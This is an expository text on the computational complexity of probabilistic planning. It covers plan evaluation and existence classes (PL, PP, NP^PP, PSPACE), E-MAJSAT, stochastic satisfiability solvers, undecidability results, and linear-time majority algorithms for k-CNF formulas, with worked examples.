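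The proof that the problem is in PL combines the model and the plan into a single Markov chain, a random process with no choices left to make. Each state of the chain pairs a state of the world with a step of the plan. If each transition probability has at most c binary digits, multiplying the transition matrix by 2^c gives a matrix of whole numbers. Each entry of this matrix's k-th power is the total probability of all k-step runs from one state to another, multiplied by 2^(ck). Known results about powers of such matrices show that logarithmic memory is enough to compare the plan's probability of success with the threshold. In practice, the step-by-step updating described earlier, a form of dynamic programming, is enough to evaluate the plan.

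The proof that the problem is PL-hard starts from a machine with logarithmic memory. The machine has only polynomially many configurations (combinations of memory contents and head positions), so an explicit model can list them all as states. One action represents the machine's random moves, and the plan repeats this action until the machine has finished. A machine for PP can have exponentially many configurations, so the corresponding construction requires a compact model.

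Liberatore calls the apparent advantage of explicit models an artificial effect of measuring time against input length. Converting a compact model with a hundred variables into an explicit one does not help a reviewer, because writing down the explicit model takes exponential time.

Evaluation is PL-complete for plans with loops in explicit models as well, but PSPACE-complete for such plans in compact models, even when every action has only one possible result. For plans that leave the order of some steps open, even an explicit model does not keep evaluation easy. Littman and colleagues obtained the following classes for the different types of plan:

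| Type of plan | Explicit model | Compact model |
|---|---|---|
| fixed sequence | PL | PP |
| branches, no loops | PL | PP |
| loops | PL | PSPACE |
| open order, value of the best order | NP | NP^PP |
| open order, value of the worst order | coNP | coNP^PP |
| open order, average value | PP | PP |

The problems are complete for the classes shown. Computing average values is PP-complete even in an explicit model, where each individual order is easy to evaluate, because k steps can have up to k! orders, and these can play the role that random outcomes play in a compact model. In the proof, the plan contains steps that set variables of a formula to true and steps that set them to false. Some orders follow a prescribed pattern that encodes an assignment, with equally many orders for each assignment. These orders succeed if the assignment satisfies the formula and fail otherwise. All other orders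 succeed with probability 1/2, so the average is above 1/2 exactly when most assignments satisfy the formula. The orders with the right pattern may be a minute fraction of the total, but they can still decide the answer because PP requires no gap around 1/2.

Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues (1997) found in *Encyclopaedia of Complexity Results for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Process Problems* that computing the value of an average or median policy can also be intractable. They classified evaluation and existence problems for many combinations of policy and notation, with classes ranging from logarithmic to exponential space. According to Liberatore, the journal version, *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* (Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2000), left open the evaluation of policies in compact models with a fully visible state, a case the circuit theorems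 cover. Mundhenk's survey of this work, *The complexity of planning with partially-observable Markov decision processes* (2000), lists the factors that affect the complexity, which include observability, compactness, the type of policy, and the number of actions relative to the number of states.

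## Why deciding whether a good plan exists is NP^PP-complete

Evaluating one plan does not show whether a better one exists. The two five-step plans for the sand castle succeed with probabilities of about 0.656 and 0.672, but a builder who never digs and tries to erect the castle five times succeeds with probability 1 − (3/4)^5 = 781/1024, or about 0.763. This is the best of the 32 possible sequences, 1/1024 better than digging once and then making four attempts. Ten actions and a hundred steps would give 10^100 sequences, and evaluating even one of them in a compact model is PP-complete.

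Littman and colleagues prove that plan existence is NP^PP-complete by reusing the evaluate action from the MAJSAT construction and letting the planner choose some of the variables' values. The result holds both for fixed sequences of actions and for loop-free plans with branches.

### E-MAJSAT

An instance of E-MAJSAT consists of a CNF formula with variables x₁ to xₙ and a number k. The problem is to decide whether the first k variables can be set so that more than half of all settings of the other n − k variables satisfy the formula. This is SAT when k = n and MAJSAT when k = 0. For values in between, one has to search for a good setting of the first k variables and do a majority count to judge each candidate. The clauses may have any length, and the problem can be easier when they are short.

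For the formula (x₁ or not x₂) and (not x₁ or x₃) with k = 1, the answer is no. If x₁ is true, x₃ must be true, and if x₁ is false, x₂ must be false, so in either case exactly half of the settings of x₂ and x₃ satisfy the formula. With k = 2, the answer is yes, because setting x₁ and x₂ to false satisfies both clauses whatever x₃ is.

E-MAJSAT is in NP^PP because a program can guess the first k values, substitute them into the formula and ask its oracle the resulting MAJSAT question. Hardness is more difficult to prove because a program for a problem in NP^PP may ask its oracle many questions, each depending on earlier answers, whereas an E-MAJSAT instance contains only one majority question. Littman and colleagues use Jacobo Torán's theorem that every problem in NP^PP can be solved by a program that asks only one question and accepts exactly when the answer is yes.

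One proof has the program guess all the oracle's answers in advance and then check them. Each check is a PP question, since PP contains the complement of every problem in it. Richard Beigel, Nick Reingold and Daniel Spielman proved in the 1990s that a list of PP questions can be merged into a single PP question whose answer is yes exactly when every answer on the list is yes. The rest of the proof follows the one for SAT. The first k variables of the formula represent the program's guesses, the remaining ones represent the paths of the PP machine, and the same padding as for MAJSAT moves the threshold back to one half.

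### From the formula to a plan

The planning model for an E-MAJSAT instance has the same n + m + 2 variables as the model for MAJSAT, all false at the start. The goal is for satisfied and done to both be true. The evaluate action now tosses coins only for xₖ₊₁ to xₙ and leaves the first k variables unchanged. Another k actions, set-x₁ to set-xₖ, each make the corresponding variable true. A plan chooses values for the first k variables by including the set actions for those it makes true, and it ends with evaluate, so k + 1 steps are enough.

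For the example formula with k = 2, the planner has four options:

| Plan | x₁ | x₂ | Values of x₃ that satisfy the formula | Success probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| evaluate | false | false | both | 1 |
| set-x₁, evaluate | true | false | true only | 1/2 |
| set-x₂, evaluate | false | true | none | 0 |
| set-x₁, set-x₂, evaluate | true | true | true only | 1/2 |

The plan that executes only evaluate succeeds with certainty. When all three variables were random, the success probability was 1/2, the average of the four values in the table.

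Here the proof needs the variable done. With k = 1, the best success probability is exactly 1/2, so the answer should be no. Without done, a plan with branches could check satisfied after evaluate and, if it was false, try again with new coin flips, raising the probability to 3/4. But no action can make satisfied true once done is true, so a second attempt doesn't help. Branching before evaluate doesn't help either, because the set actions are deterministic. A plan with a success probability above 1/2 therefore exists exactly when the E-MAJSAT answer is yes.

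Membership in NP^PP needs only the guess-and-evaluate argument given earlier, since the size bound keeps the plan polynomial.

Liberatore similarly extended the proof for circuit policies, which uses one action per coin toss, by adding two actions for each chosen variable. One adds the variable to the state, and the other adds its negation. Only assignments listed in the right order earn a reward, so a policy gains nothing by skipping or repeating a toss.

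A program that only answers whether a good plan exists can also be used to find one. For each possible first action, we ask whether some good plan begins with it. We keep an action for which the answer is yes, then repeat the process for the next step. For the sand castle with five steps and a threshold of 0.762, the answer is always no for dig and yes for erect, so finding the best plan takes at most ten questions.

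### Guessing a plan and evaluating it

The same argument gives an upper bound for many kinds of plan. If evaluation belongs to a class C, then existence belongs to NP^C, because a program can guess a small plan and evaluate it with an oracle for C. Whether existence is also complete for NP^C needs a separate proof, and Littman and colleagues found that it usually is:

| Kind of problem | Evaluation | Existence of a small plan |
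|---|---|---|
| certain outcomes, fixed sequence, compact model | P | NP |
| uncertain outcomes, fixed sequence, explicit model | PL | NP |
| uncertain outcomes, no loops, compact model | PP | NP^PP |
| uncertain outcomes, loops, compact model | PSPACE | PSPACE |

In the first two rows the oracle adds nothing, because a polynomial-time program can evaluate the plan without it. In the last row, a program with polynomial memory can evaluate every small plan in turn, so NP^PSPACE equals PSPACE.

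The second row shows that finding a small plan is hard even in an explicit model, where evaluating a plan takes only simple arithmetic. The proof starts from a formula with m clauses. The first action picks a clause at random, and the next n actions assign values to the variables in order. The state records only which clause was picked and whether any value assigned so far satisfies it. A sequence that encodes a satisfying assignment succeeds with probability 1. Any other sequence leaves at least one clause unsatisfied, so its success probability is at most 1 − 1/m. For the example formula, setting x₁ to false and x₂ to true fails whenever the first clause is picked, which happens half of the time.

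Plans that leave the order of some steps open don't fit the pattern. In an explicit model, computing such a plan's average value over all orders is PP-complete, but deciding whether a good plan exists is only NP-complete. If the average is above the threshold, the value of the best order is too, and that order is a fixed sequence that a nondeterministic program can guess and evaluate directly.

### How far apart evaluation and existence are

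PP lies inside NP^PP, but nobody has proved that the classes differ. Plan evaluation and plan existence are both NP-hard, and a polynomial-time algorithm for either would give one for the other. If plan evaluation had a polynomial-time algorithm, PP and NP would both equal P. A PP oracle would then add no power, so NP^PP would also equal P. Conversely, a polynomial-time algorithm for plan existence could evaluate any fixed sequence of actions if the model included a step counter that let each action work only at its own place in the sequence.

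Even with a good tool for evaluating plans, finding a good plan can be much harder than evaluating one. Evaluating a plan takes one call to the tool, but finding a good plan may take a call for each of exponentially many candidates, unless the tool can rule out many of them at once.

In deterministic planning, where every action has a certain result, a reviewer can check a proposed plan by following it to the goal. When outcomes are uncertain and the model is compact, a reviewer who is given a plan does not have to search for one, but evaluating it is still PP-complete. Confirming that no small plan does better is a coNP^PP problem, so a reviewer should not expect a planner to supply a short proof that its plan is optimal.

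### Without a bound on the plan's size

A plan that sees the whole state and may be arbitrarily large can react differently to every possible course of events. Suppose i steps remain. The best achievable success probability from state s is then

Vᵢ(s) = max over actions a of the sum over s′ of t(s, a, s′) · Vᵢ₋₁(s′),

where V₀ is 1 in goal states and 0 elsewhere. A program can compute this recursively with polynomial memory if the horizon is polynomial, since at each level it has to remember only one state, one action and a running sum. It never writes the plan down, which could take exponential space.

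Littman (1997), in *Probabilistic Propositional Planning*, proved that this version of plan existence is PSPACE-complete and that it becomes EXP-complete without a limit on the number of steps. Because P is provably smaller than EXP, no polynomial-time algorithm exists for the version without a limit. The completeness results for PP and NP^PP rule out polynomial-time algorithms only if those classes are also larger than P, which has not been proved.

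*Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability* (Rintanen, 2004) sketches a more direct proof of EXP-hardness by encoding an alternating Turing machine as a planning problem. The plan's actions represent the machine's existential ("there is") choices, and random outcomes represent its universal ("for all") choices. The machine accepts exactly when some plan reaches the goal with certainty, so the problem remains EXP-hard even with a threshold of 1.

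The size bound therefore makes the problem easier in compact models, as far as anyone knows, but harder in explicit ones. In explicit models, deciding whether an unrestricted plan exists is P-complete, while deciding whether a small one exists is NP-complete. In the proof with the random clause, an unrestricted plan could set the values according to which clause came up and satisfy only that clause, which is always possible, whereas a short sequence has to satisfy every clause with the same values.

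For compact models, the results for plans that see all or part of the state are:

| What the plan can see | Horizon | Plan of bounded size | Plan of any size |
|---|---|---|---|
| the whole state | polynomial | NP^PP | PSPACE |
| the whole state | unlimited | PSPACE | EXP |
| part of the state | polynomial | NP^PP | PSPACE |
| part of the state | unlimited | PSPACE | undecidable |

Littman and colleagues give EXPSPACE (exponential memory) for the last entry in the third row. This is correct when the horizon is polynomial in the number of states, which can be exponential in the length of the model's description. When the horizon is polynomial in the length of the description, a recursion over possible observations needs only polynomial memory.

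### An undecidable version

Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999) proved in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* that plan existence with an unlimited horizon is undecidable, which means that no algorithm, however long it runs, answers the question correctly for every model. Their result also covers versions that allow some tolerance. The proof uses the emptiness problem for probabilistic finite automata. Such an automaton reads a word one letter at a time and moves at random among finitely many states, with a matrix of transition probabilities for each letter. The problem is to decide whether it accepts any word with probability above a given threshold.

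A plan without observations is a sequence of actions, so actions correspond to letters, plans to words and goal states to accepting states. As Rintanen points out, there may always be a longer word with a higher probability of success, and the threshold does not in general give a bound on the length. The problem is undecidable for every fixed threshold strictly between 0 and 1. It is decidable when the threshold is 1, because then only the set of possible states at each step matters, and there are finitely many such sets.

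*Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable* (Rote, 2024) presents three proofs of the underlying theorem. In one family of proofs, finding a good plan amounts to solving the Post correspondence problem, which is undecidable. Given a list of word pairs, the problem is to find a sequence of pairs, with repetitions allowed, whose first words, when joined, spell the same string as the second words. For the pairs (a, ab) and (bb, b), taking the first pair and then the second works because both sides spell abb.

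A later paper, Rote's *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness Is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton*, uses one matrix for each pair. Multiplying the matrices joins the words, so each sequence produces two words v and w, written as strings of digits. With suitable vectors at the two ends, the product equals

10^(−2|v|)/99 − (0.v − 0.w)²,

where |v| is the number of digits in v, and 0.v is the decimal fraction with those digits. The result is positive when v equals w and negative otherwise. Further steps turn the matrices into genuine probabilities, after which a sequence has an acceptance probability above 1/7 exactly when it solves the correspondence problem.

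Rote proved undecidability for a single fixed automaton with seven states, where only the starting distribution varies. The earlier proof in the 2024 paper required eleven states. Evaluating any given sequence in Rote's automaton takes only arithmetic with 7 × 7 matrices, but no program can decide in general whether a good sequence exists. The difficulty comes from the unlimited length of the plans, not from compact notation.

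### Optimal policies that are too large to store

Liberatore proved that some optimal policies are too large to write down, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. The proof constructs one decision process for each number n. First, an action adds random literals to a list until they form a formula with m = (2n)³ clauses of three literals each, enough to encode any set of such clauses. The policy then bets on whether the formula is satisfiable, and n coin tosses generate an assignment.

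Betting on "unsatisfiable" always earns a reward of 2. Betting on "satisfiable" earns 2^(n+1) if the random assignment satisfies the formula and 1 if it doesn't. If the formula has no satisfying assignment, the bet on "satisfiable" therefore earns 1. If it has at least one, the expected reward is at least (2^n − 1)/2^n + 2, which is 2.875 for n = 3. An optimal policy must therefore bet on "satisfiable" exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

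A small circuit for this policy would solve SAT for every formula of this kind with n variables. If such circuits existed for all n, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level, by the Karp-Lipton theorem. The same holds for any other polynomial-size data structure from which a program can quickly compute the best action. Liberatore also argued that if optimal policies were always small, PSPACE would be contained in NP^PP, because deciding whether a policy of any size reaches a given reward is PSPACE-hard, and small policies could be guessed and evaluated within NP^PP.

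The theorem concerns exactly optimal policies and implies little about nearly optimal ones. In Liberatore's example, the policy of always betting on "unsatisfiable" takes almost no space. For n = 3, its expected reward is less than 10^−11 below the optimum, because a random list of 216 clauses almost never has a satisfying assignment.

Liberatore also considered planners that supply a value function, a circuit that gives the expected reward from every state for every number of remaining steps. If each action has a short list of possible results in each state, a program can check the value function at any one state by adding up a few terms, and a single inconsistent state proves the function wrong. Checking the whole function is coNP-complete, which is probably easier than evaluating a policy directly, which is PP-complete. However, some small policies have no small value function unless NP^PP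 equals the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

### Stochastic satisfiability and its solvers

Littman and colleagues hoped that methods for NP-complete problems would extend to NP^PP, partly because random instances of PP problems had behaved much like those of NP problems in early experiments. In 1998, Stephen Majercik and Littman presented MAXPLAN, an early planner that took this approach. It translates a planning problem into E-MAJSAT, with chosen variables for the actions and random variables for their outcomes, and searches through the assignments. At a chosen variable it keeps the higher of the two branches' success probabilities, and at a random variable it takes their weighted average.

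The same two rules define stochastic satisfiability, which *Dependency Stochastic Boolean Satisfiability* (2019) traces to Christos Papadimitriou's "games against nature" of 1985. Each variable is either chosen or random, and the order of the variables matters. In the example formula, choosing x₁ before the values of x₂ and x₃ are known gives a success probability of 1/2. Choosing x₁ afterwards raises this to 3/4, because some value of x₁ satisfies the formula unless x₂ is true and x₃ is false. Formulas that put all the choices first are called exist-random, and finding the best setting of their chosen variables is the optimisation version of E-MAJSAT. When chosen and random variables can alternate arbitrarily, stochastic satisfiability is PSPACE-complete, as is deciding whether a good plan of any size exists when the horizon is polynomial.

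Solvers can also use the effect of the order to avoid evaluating every candidate. Making a choice later can never lower the best success probability. A solver can therefore compute an upper bound for a partial assignment by treating the remaining choices as if they came after the random variables. It can discard the partial assignment if this bound is no higher than the success probability of a solution it has already found.

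The formulas vary widely in how hard they are to solve in practice. *DPER*, an exist-random solver based on dynamic programming, was first meant to run on formulas from fairness checks in machine learning, but *DPER* (2022) reports that the 212 exist-random formulas among them each took less than a second. The paper instead compares the solver with DC-SSAT and erSSAT on 849 harder formulas, allowing 1,000 seconds per formula on one processor core.

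Some solvers address a wider class of problems. *A New Exact Solver for (Weighted) Max#SAT* (2022) describes functional E-MAJSAT, the optimisation version of E-MAJSAT, as the search for the setting with the greatest weighted count. Fan and Jiang's *SharpSSAT* handles stochastic satisfiability and also returns the winning choices as functions of the random outcomes that precede them. For a planning problem, these functions are the plan, which a reviewer needs in addition to its probability.

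The most direct exact method pairs a SAT solver, which proposes settings, with a program that computes the probability for each. *Solving Satisfiability Modulo Counting Exactly with Probabilistic Circuits* (2025) compares a new solver with several such pairs, which combine the SAT solver Lingeling with two inference programs and three model counters. *Solving Stochastic Constraints by Oracle-based Gradient Descent and Interval Arithmetic* (2026) extends the exist-random problem to real-valued variables. Its solver searches for the choices that maximise the probability of meeting a set of constraints.

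## How the choice of threshold changes the difficulty

The PP-completeness proof for plan evaluation uses a success probability threshold of 1/2. A reviewer may only want to know whether the plan can succeed at all, or whether it is certain to succeed. Both questions are probably easier.

### Possible success and certain success

When the threshold is 0, the problem is to decide whether a plan's success probability is above 0. This problem is in NP because one run that has positive probability and ends in a goal state proves that the plan can succeed, and a program can check such a run quickly. The action evaluate tests a random assignment to a formula, so the plan that executes it once has a positive success probability exactly when the formula has a satisfying assignment. Deciding whether a formula has a satisfying assignment is SAT, so the problem is also NP-hard.

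Deciding whether a plan is certain to succeed is in coNP, because one possible run that ends outside the goal disproves certainty. To show that the problem is coNP-hard, we replace the goal variable *satisfied* with a variable *violated*, which *evaluate* makes true if at least one clause variable is false. The plan is then certain to succeed exactly when no assignment satisfies the formula. The old goal would have made the question easy, because making all the literals in one clause false violates a CNF formula, so only a formula without clauses holds for every assignment.

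Both answers depend only on which probabilities in the model are zero. A reviewer can use an ordinary SAT solver to answer either question.

For compact models in general, every rational threshold strictly between 0 and 1 is as hard as 1/2, because adding a coin toss at the start of a plan can also move the threshold away from 1/2. Suppose a plan succeeds with probability p. If a biased coin toss makes it succeed immediately 80% of the time, and the plan runs as before otherwise, the new success probability is 0.8 + 0.2p, which exceeds 0.9 exactly when p exceeds 1/2. For thresholds below 1/2, that outcome of the toss makes the plan fail instead.

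### Majority questions about short clauses

The threshold affects difficulty in more surprising ways when the formula has short clauses. A k-CNF is a CNF formula with at most k literals per clause. *MAJORITY-3SAT (and Related Problems) in Polynomial Time* (Akmal and Williams, 2021) proves that for every fixed k and every fixed rational threshold ρ between 0 and 1, an algorithm can decide in linear time whether at least a fraction ρ of all assignments satisfies a given k-CNF. The best earlier method counted all the satisfying assignments, which took exponential time.

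The usual hardness argument moves the threshold by padding, which requires a formula with exactly t satisfying assignments for any desired t. Formulas with short clauses can't provide this for every t. For example, a single clause with three literals rules out 1/8 of all assignments, so no 3-CNF formula has a satisfying fraction strictly between 7/8 and 1.

The event organiser from earlier illustrates the case k = 2. Each helper attends with probability 1/2, and each task needs at least one of two particular helpers. Suppose the organiser only wants to know whether the probability of success is at least 1/2. If three of the tasks involve six different helpers, the chance of covering all three is (3/4)^3, or about 0.42, so the answer is no whatever the other tasks are.

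If a search for tasks with no helpers in common stops after one or two, every remaining task shares a helper with those already picked. The picked tasks have at most four helpers between them, and the organiser can consider each combination of these helpers attending or not. In each case, every task still open depends on one particular helper outside this group. If j different helpers are needed, they all turn up with probability 1/2^j.

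For example, suppose three tasks need A or B, A or C, and B or D. Each task has A or B as a possible helper, so we can consider which of those two attend. If both attend, every task is covered. If only A attends, D must also come, and if only B attends, C must also come, so each of these cases succeeds half the time. If neither attends, the event fails. The success probability is therefore (1 + 1/2 + 1/2 + 0)/4 = 1/2, which meets the threshold "at least 1/2" but not "more than 1/2".

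For two-literal clauses, the exact probability is hard to compute only when it is small. With a threshold of 1%, 17 disjoint tasks (tasks with no helper in common) are enough to show that the probability is below the threshold. Otherwise there are at most 16 disjoint tasks, and the exact probability is a sum over at most 3^16 (about 43 million) cases, however many tasks the plan has.

### Three literals and sunflowers

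With three literals per clause, the first step is the same. Disjoint clauses hold independently, each with probability 7/8, so six of them limit the fraction of satisfying assignments to at most (7/8)^6, or about 0.449. If a maximal set of disjoint three-literal clauses has at most five members, then every three-literal clause in the formula contains at least one of their 15 or fewer variables. At most 7^5 = 16,807 settings of these variables satisfy the chosen clauses. Each setting leaves a 2-CNF formula, but counting the satisfying assignments of 2-CNF formulas is already #P-hard.

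Akmal and Williams therefore look for disjoint clauses again, this time in each of the remaining 2-CNFs. If there are few, fixing their variables leaves only single literals, and the program can count exactly. If there are several hundred, most of them must be three-literal clauses of the original formula that have lost a literal. There are only 30 literals they could have lost, so at least eight clauses lost the same one. Call it ℓ. The original formula then contains

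(ℓ or a₁ or b₁), (ℓ or a₂ or b₂), …, (ℓ or a₈ or b₈),

where the a's and b's belong to 16 different variables. Combinatorialists call such a collection a sunflower. Its clauses share a core, here ℓ, and have no other variables in common.

If ℓ is false, all eight pairs must hold, which happens with probability (3/4)^8, or about 0.1. If ℓ is true, every clause in the sunflower is satisfied. But if some other clause does not contain ℓ, that clause fails at least 1/8 of the time when ℓ is true, so the satisfying fraction is at most 1/2 × 0.1 + 1/2 × 0.875, or about 0.49, and the answer is no. If every clause contains ℓ, setting ℓ to true satisfies the formula, and the answer is yes. The program checks at the start for a literal that appears in every clause.

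For other thresholds and longer clauses, the program repeats this step. When it finds a large sunflower, it simplifies the formula as if the core held. This ignores the satisfying assignments in which the core fails, which are a tiny fraction if the sunflower is large enough. Ignoring them is safe because the fraction that the program does count is a sum of a limited number of powers of 1/2, and such a sum can't lie just below the threshold. For example, with a threshold of 1/2 and at most three terms, the largest sum below the threshold is 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 = 7/16. Any total below 1/2 is therefore at least 1/16 short, so an ignored fraction of less than 1/16 can't change the answer.

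The published linear time bound is too large to guarantee a usable program. For 3-CNFs and a threshold of 1/2, its constant is over 10^118. Akmal and Williams deliberately used loose bounds and expect that a smaller constant is possible. But as the threshold ρ shrinks, their bound grows as a tower of exponentials whose height increases with log(1/ρ), and they leave open whether one can do much better. The running time is polynomial in 1/ρ only for 2-CNFs.

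### A gap below every threshold

Tantau (2022), in *On the Satisfaction Probability of k-CNF Formulas*, proved that for every k and every threshold p, there is an interval just below p that contains no k-CNF formula's satisfying fraction. The width of this gap depends on k and p but not on the number of variables.

Sampling is therefore a reliable way to decide whether at least a fraction p of assignments satisfy a k-CNF, although it can fail on majority questions in general. A program can draw random assignments, estimate the fraction to within less than half the width of the gap, and answer correctly with high probability. A deterministic version, which Tantau takes from earlier work by Luca Trevisan, runs in linear time. It also covers irrational thresholds such as π/4, which the original proof did not. Tantau gives another algorithm that doesn't need to know the width of the gap, which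 makes it more practical to implement.

It also follows that a "no" always has a short proof. If the fraction is below p, some set of at most S clauses is enough to force it below p, where S depends only on k and p. In the organiser's case with a threshold of 1/2, three tasks with six different helpers form such a set. Satisfiability has no such fixed bound. For example, take a formula stating that the points of a ring can be coloured with two colours so that neighbours differ. If the number of points is odd, the formula is unsatisfiable, but removing any one clause makes it satisfiable. This holds however long the ring is.

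### "At least half" and "more than half"

For CNF formulas with clauses of any length, it makes no difference to the complexity whether the question is "at least half" or "more than half". One can turn the second into the first by adding n new variables and a single clause that requires at least one of them to be true. This multiplies the satisfying fraction by 1 − 1/2^n, which pushes a formula at exactly one half just below it and leaves any formula that was above one half still above. But the new clause has n literals, so the method is not available for k-CNFs, and there the two questions come apart. These are the results of Akmal and Williams for this and some related changes:

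| Question about a k-CNF | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do at least half of all assignments satisfy it? | P | P | P |
| Do more than half? | P | P | NP-complete |
| Do at least half, if one clause of any length is added? | P | NP-hard | PP-complete |
| Does some setting of the chosen variables leave at least half? | P | NP-complete | NP-complete |

Adding the same new variable z to every clause of a 3-CNF proves the hardness result in the second row. The half of all assignments that make z true satisfy the resulting 4-CNF, so more than half satisfy it exactly when the original 3-CNF is satisfiable. If the 3-CNF has n variables and a single satisfying assignment, the fraction of assignments that satisfy the 4-CNF is 1/2 + 1/2^(n+1). Fractions can therefore be arbitrarily close to the threshold from above, since the gaps lie only below it. The construction does not prove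 hardness for k = 3, because it would start from a 2-CNF, whose satisfiability can be decided in polynomial time.

Deciding "more than half" is nevertheless in NP for every k, so it still looks easier than PP-complete problems. When the linear-time algorithm answers yes to "at least half", it has either shown that the fraction is above one half or found a set of satisfying assignments that makes up exactly half of all assignments. In the second case, a single satisfying assignment outside that set proves that the fraction is above one half.

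Tantau classified the question of whether more than a fraction p of assignments satisfy a k-CNF, for every k and every p. Each case is either NP-complete, NL-complete, or simple enough for constant-depth circuits to answer. NL is the class of problems that a nondeterministic machine can solve with logarithmic memory, and all of them are in P. The difficulty doesn't rise or fall steadily with the threshold. For 4-CNFs, the question is NP-complete at 15/32, NL-complete at 63/128, NP-complete again at 1/2, and trivial at 15/16, because a single clause already limits the fraction to at most 15/16.

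The third row of the table is perhaps the most surprising, since one might expect to get rid of the long clause by trying its literals one by one. But the linear-time algorithm only compares a fraction with a threshold, and combining the results for the separate literals would require much more precise counts. The proof for k = 4 shows what a long clause can do. Take a 3-CNF F, add a new variable x to each of its clauses, and add the clause (not x or y₁ or … or yₜ) with t further variables. If F holds for a fraction f of its assignments, the new formula holds for

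f/2 + (1 − 1/2^t)/2

of its own. This is at least 1/2 exactly when f is at least 1/2^t. The long clause thus turns a question about an exponentially small threshold into one about one half, and questions about exponentially small thresholds are PP-complete even for 3-CNFs.

### High, middle and low digits of the count

PP-completeness at these small thresholds is an older result. *Phase transitions of PP-complete satisfiability problems*, by Bailey, Dalmau and Kolaitis, studied questions such as whether a 3-CNF with n variables has at least 2^(n/2) satisfying assignments, the square root of the total 2^n. Akmal and Williams cite the same work for thresholds of the form 2^(n/t). As a share of all assignments, such a threshold shrinks exponentially as n grows, so the linear-time theorem, which requires a fixed fraction, does not apply.

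A program can find the first t binary digits of the satisfying fraction of a k-CNF by solving t threshold problems, one for each digit. For fixed k and t, this takes linear time. Ten digits determine the fraction to within 1/1,024. A binary search for the exact success probability starts the same way, but it must continue to the last digit, which requires thresholds whose denominators grow with n.

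The last digit of the count indicates whether the number of satisfying assignments is odd or even. Valiant showed in 2006 that this is hard to determine even for 2-CNFs. A fast randomised algorithm for this problem would give fast randomised algorithms for all of NP.

### Searching for a good setting with short clauses

In E-MAJSAT, the planner chooses the values of some variables and the rest are random. Limiting each clause to k literals lowers the problem's complexity from NP^PP-complete to NP-complete for k of 3 or more. A program can guess the chosen values, substitute them and run the linear-time algorithm on what remains, so it no longer needs a PP oracle. Hardness follows from adding the clause (y₁ or y₂), where y₁ and y₂ are random variables, to any 3-CNF over the chosen variables. The best setting then succeeds with probability 3/4 if the 3-CNF is satisfiable and 0 if it is not.

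Akmal and Williams conclude that SAT solvers could in principle handle such problems without a counting program. For k = 2, even the search takes polynomial time.

Akmal and Williams also considered the case where chance sets both groups of variables. The question is then whether, for at least half of the settings of the first group, at least half of the settings of the second satisfy the formula. As far as anyone knows, this is harder than PP for general formulas. Akmal and Williams solved it in polynomial time for k = 2 and conjectured that the same was possible for every k, which Tantau then proved.

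### Why plan evaluation stays hard

Before 2021, many researchers assumed that majority questions stay hard for 3-CNFs. Akmal and Williams list 18 works from 2000 to 2020 on planning, Bayesian networks and other subjects. Some of these works asserted that the questions stay hard, while others noted that this was open. There was similar confusion about E-MAJSAT with three literals per clause. Williams admits he made the mistake too.

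SAT, parity questions and many other problems are as hard for 3-CNFs as for formulas with longer clauses, because one can use extra variables to split a long clause into short ones. For example, (a or b or c or d) becomes (a or b or u), together with three short clauses which ensure that u is true exactly when c or d is. The rewriting preserves the number of satisfying assignments, since a, b, c and d determine u, but each extra variable of this kind halves the fraction of assignments that are satisfying. In this example, the fraction falls from 15 of 16 to 15 of 32.

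Littman and colleagues' theorem on plan evaluation doesn't depend on the mistaken belief, because their proof starts from MAJSAT with clauses of any length. A reviewer might still hope to use the new algorithm by writing the plan as a 3-CNF. This is easy for plans made of very simple actions, such as the nine-step plan for (x₁ or not x₂) and (not x₁ or x₃), because a few short clauses describe each action.

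The resulting formula has three variables for the coin tosses and six for the values that later steps compute: four for the clause variables as they change and two for pass₁ and pass₂. The coin tosses determine all six. The plan succeeds for 4 of the 8 coin outcomes, but only 4 of the 512 assignments satisfy the 3-CNF, so a threshold of 1/2 for the plan becomes 1/128 for the formula. In general, d determined variables change the threshold from θ to θ/2^d, and d grows with the length of the plan. This produces the kind of exponentially small threshold for which the question is PP-complete.

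### Plans that do benefit

The linear-time results do apply to plans, such as the organiser's event, that succeed when many conditions all hold, provided that each condition depends directly on a few independent random bits. Each can be any yes/no condition on k bits, because any such condition can be written as a k-CNF over the same bits, with no extra variables. There may be any number of conditions, and they may overlap in any way. But a condition that depends on the outcome of a long chain of earlier steps does not qualify, even if each step is simple, because it may depend on all the chain's random bits.

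One of the two threshold questions is also easy for plans with many backups. Suppose a plan succeeds if at least one of several routes works, and each route requires at most k random bits to come out right. The plan fails when every route has at least one wrong bit, which is a k-CNF condition. Its success probability is more than θ exactly when its failure probability is not at least 1 − θ. So for these plans, "more than θ" is the easy question, and "at least θ" can be NP-hard.

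These results are less useful at very high thresholds for plans that need every condition to hold. A condition on k fair bits that can fail does so with probability at least 1/2^k. If the plan has to succeed with probability 0.999, every condition that can fail must depend on at least ten bits, because 1/2^9 is already about 0.002. Two such conditions on ten bits each, with no bits in common, bring the probability of success below 0.999. Using biased events doesn't help, because an event with probability 1/1,024 takes ten fair bits to represent. The more reliable the plan has to be, the larger k becomes, and the constants in the general algorithm are enormous even for k = 3.

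The short proofs of a "no" remain useful, however. To reject a plan, a reviewer needs only a few disjoint conditions whose combined chance of holding is below the threshold, and can often find them by reading through the list once. The 2024 revision of Tantau's paper has a counterpart for exact values. If the satisfying fraction of a k-CNF is exactly p, for some fixed p above 0, the formula is equivalent to one whose size depends only on k and p. For example, a formula with a thousand short clauses that holds for exactly half of all assignments can be rewritten as a condition on a limited number of variables.

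## Budget overruns and quantiles in small explicit models

If a model lists its states explicitly, a reviewer can compute a plan's success probability with simple arithmetic. But if the steps take time or money, the reviewer may also want to know how likely the plan is to stay within a budget, or what budget would be enough in 95% of cases. These questions can be PP-hard even for a model with very few states, because the amounts of time or money can be large numbers.

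Suppose three steps add 3, 5 and 8 to a plan's cost, each with probability 1/2 and independently of the others, and the budget is 8. There are eight equally likely outcomes:

| Steps that cost something | Total cost | Within the budget? |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | yes |
| first | 3 | yes |
| second | 5 | yes |
| third | 8 | yes |
| first and second | 8 | yes |
| first and third | 11 | no |
| second and third | 13 | no |
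| all three | 16 | no |

Five of the eight outcomes stay within the budget, so the probability of doing so is 5/8.

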